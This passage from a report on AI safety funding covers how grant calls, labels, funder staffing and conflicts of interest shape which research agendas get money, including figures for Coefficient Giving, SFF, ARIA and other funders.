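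Funding decisions that have little to do with research can affect one-person agendas. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, who had received an earlier grant, because of public statements it found objectionable. Natural abstractions research depends heavily on Wentworth, so the decision affected most of that agenda. A similar decision about one interpretability researcher would hardly change total funding for interpretability.

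### How calls for proposals steer topics

Funders often invite applications on topics they have chosen in advance. Here are some examples from Manifund and McAleese:

| Call | Topics | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Red-teaming and evaluations | $10 million in all |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | Scalable oversight, interpretability and using weak models to supervise strong ones | $10 million in all |
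| Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, 2026 | Multi-agent safety | Up to $1 million each, for one to two years |
| AI Forge, a US government programme, 2026 | Interpretability, control, robustness and assurance | About $1.5 million each, for one year |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | AI that accepts correction and shutdown | $132,000 for eight applicants in the first round |

All of these topics are subproblems. A researcher with a complete plan could apply for money to work on one part of it, but a one- or two-year grant is a poor fit for a plan whose parts may take many years to combine.

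The calls reach academics who might otherwise never have thought about the field. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data research institute at Ohio State University, describes a seminar where a university fundraiser took faculty through open calls from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Seminars like this can bring a funder's topics into a university, but it is unclear from the recap whether anyone changed their research or only found new money for work they were already doing.

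Funding calls can also influence how people describe the field. *Methodology* includes Coefficient Giving's call and the Alignment Project in its list of other reviews and taxonomies. Arb Research even lists the Coefficient Giving call as one of the 57 outputs on red-teaming, though one misplaced item makes no difference to the totals. If reviewers use a funder's categories and newcomers use the reviews to choose a topic, the funder influences research through the reviews as well as through its grants.

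Some evidence points the other way. SFF expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom Track of its 2026 main round but recommended $31 million, so applicants and evaluators had a lot of influence on the result. The Alignment Project made a grant for Scientist AI through an open call. Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders of new safety organisations to apply for between $200,000 and more than $200 million. It has a list of initiatives it wants to fund, but a founder with a complete plan could plausibly apply.

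The largest sums for complete routes were awarded differently. ARIA built a programme around Dalrymple's plan, and Resolution got its grant six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. So open calls probably push academics towards subproblems, while support for complete routes depends more on whether a few people at large funders believe in a particular plan.

### What people call their work

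Researchers may also describe the same work differently for different funders. The best example in the reviews is Vanessa Kosoy. The 2024 review lists ARIA as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda, but according to a footnote, the support is indirect because ARIA funds Kosoy for work on guaranteed-safe AI.

This affects a count by agenda even if every label is accurate. Kosoy is counted under the learning-theoretic agenda, while the ARIA grant is counted under guaranteed-safe AI. The learning-theoretic agenda therefore looks less well funded than it is, and anyone who also counts Kosoy under guaranteed-safe AI counts the same person twice. There is no sign that Kosoy changed direction to get the money. The two agendas overlap, and the same mathematics could easily serve both.

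It would be a bigger problem if several researchers relabelled their work, but there is little direct evidence of this. The 2023 reviewers complained that people misused the word "alignment" because it attracts money and goodwill. They were mostly worried about unrelated work being passed off as alignment, which would make the field look larger and the end-to-end share look smaller. Relabelling could also make that share look larger, for example if people who verify ordinary software called their work guaranteed-safe AI because ARIA funds it.

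Funders also choose their own labels. Schmidt Sciences now calls its AI safety programme "Science of Trustworthy AI". The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" covers model safety, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If only a quarter of its expected $250 million goes to AI safety in the usual sense, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 rises from 54% to 60%.

### Researchers without funding

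People without grants are easy to miss, especially if they have no employer and have published little. One reader of the 2024 review, who had no funding, asked to be added to its spreadsheet and described a plan to build a superintelligence out of simple, readable code, starting with game theory. The staff estimate for such a project would be one person, compared with the two that the first review listed for the learning-theoretic agenda.

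Nobody knows how many others there are, but rejected applications give some idea of the demand for funding. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581, and the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round funded eight of more than 100. That leaves at least 1,380 unsuccessful applications, more than twice McAleese's 604 technical FTEs.

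Most of these applications do not come from missing researchers, because some people apply to several funders, many already have jobs, and grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of its applications. But if one in twenty came from someone trying to pursue a complete route, that would be 69 applications, about the same as the number of FTEs in the main 2025 estimate. Even a few serious applicants among them could change the end-to-end share.

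The Long-Term Future Fund was the source of money that best suited such people. The 2024 review lists it or its parent organisation as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions and Altair's project on formalising agency. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, and the fund closed in August 2026. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also supports individuals and early-stage projects, but had published no grants by November.

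BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has filled part of the gap with 1,276 grants totalling $9.2 million. The average grant is about $7,000, enough for a small project or a few weeks of work but not for years of theory. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety full time, so a new theorist could get more than the average grant.

### The funders' side

Coefficient Giving argues that the field has too little money and should rely less on a few major donors, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which summarises an article by the organisation. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the money will fall in 2026, although its own giving is still growing fast. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351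 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

The reason for the rush is that AI with enormous effects on society may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. It says staff time is now the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams, or about $23 million in expected grants per person.

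Large grants to established teams are attractive because investigating a grant takes time whether it is worth $55,000 (the amount listed for QACI in 2024) or $160 million. A grantmaker who has to give away $23 million a year can't spend many weeks evaluating a theorist who needs one salary. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

But this isn't necessarily bad for complete routes. The organisation gave its largest AI safety grant to Resolution. It also gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood, $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The staff-time problem probably hurts small agendas more than ambitious ones.

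Resolution alone has 9% of the philanthropic money expected in 2026 if all $160 million of its grant counts as end-to-end, or 6% if only the guaranteed part does. By comparison, end-to-end agendas had 3.3% of the staff in the main estimate for 2025. The comparison is rough because Resolution will spend the money over more than one year and fits only the wide definition of end-to-end, which gave 5.9% of staff. Still, the grant is evidence that large funders do not ignore complete routes.

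A few donors can also delegate decisions to many people. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, and 12 part-time recommenders evaluated applications for its 2026 main round. If their judgments are independent, SFF's money can support a wider range of plans than a single grantmaker would choose. The Herfindahl index doesn't reflect this because it counts SFF as one funder.

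To save time, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes unusual plans easier to fund, because fewer people can block them, but it also makes a plan's chances depend more on which grantmaker looks at it.

Some new funders have different rules. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that supports people at any stage of their career, including those working on loss of control. These funders are small compared with Coefficient Giving, but one extra source of money could determine whether a three-person agenda continues.

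### When the funder pays for the count

The reviews also need money. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's 2025 review. The 2024 review acknowledges donors on Manifund and "top-up funding" from Open Philanthropy. Gavin Leech wrote the 2023 review without funding, although he had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant.

Reviewers who depend on Coefficient Giving have a conflict of interest, since they might hesitate to conclude that its grants neglect an important kind of work. The end-to-end category appears in the unfunded review but not in the two funded ones, which might look suspicious.

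However, the change was part of a wider reorganisation of the agendas. There is no evidence that Coefficient Giving asked for particular results, and the reviewers disclosed its support. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want a count paid for by a different funder, but not to discard the existing counts.

Manifund is in a similar position because its bulletin ranks funders, including Manifund itself. The bulletin lists Manifund at $8 million of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, so any bias in that entry would hardly affect the concentration figures.

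### Why the 2025 review has no funding totals

Arb Research stopped collecting public funding figures for its 2025 review, and the review gives no reason. The agenda entries still name funders, but without amounts.

The likely reason is that the figures took a lot of work and weren't very useful. The 2024 reviewers had hoped to show funders what had already been funded and by how much, but admitted that this "proves to be hard". About 30 of their entries had "N/A" or a question mark instead of an amount, and fewer had a usable figure. The gaps were worst for large topics. Interpretability, for example, got money from "everyone, roughly", including companies that don't publish separate budgets for it.

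Even the biggest philanthropic funder's public records were incomplete for 2026. By November, Coefficient Giving's database listed about $287 million of grants for the year in the two funds that Manifund uses, but the organisation had committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone. The database omitted the $160 million for Resolution, the largest recent grant for a complete route.
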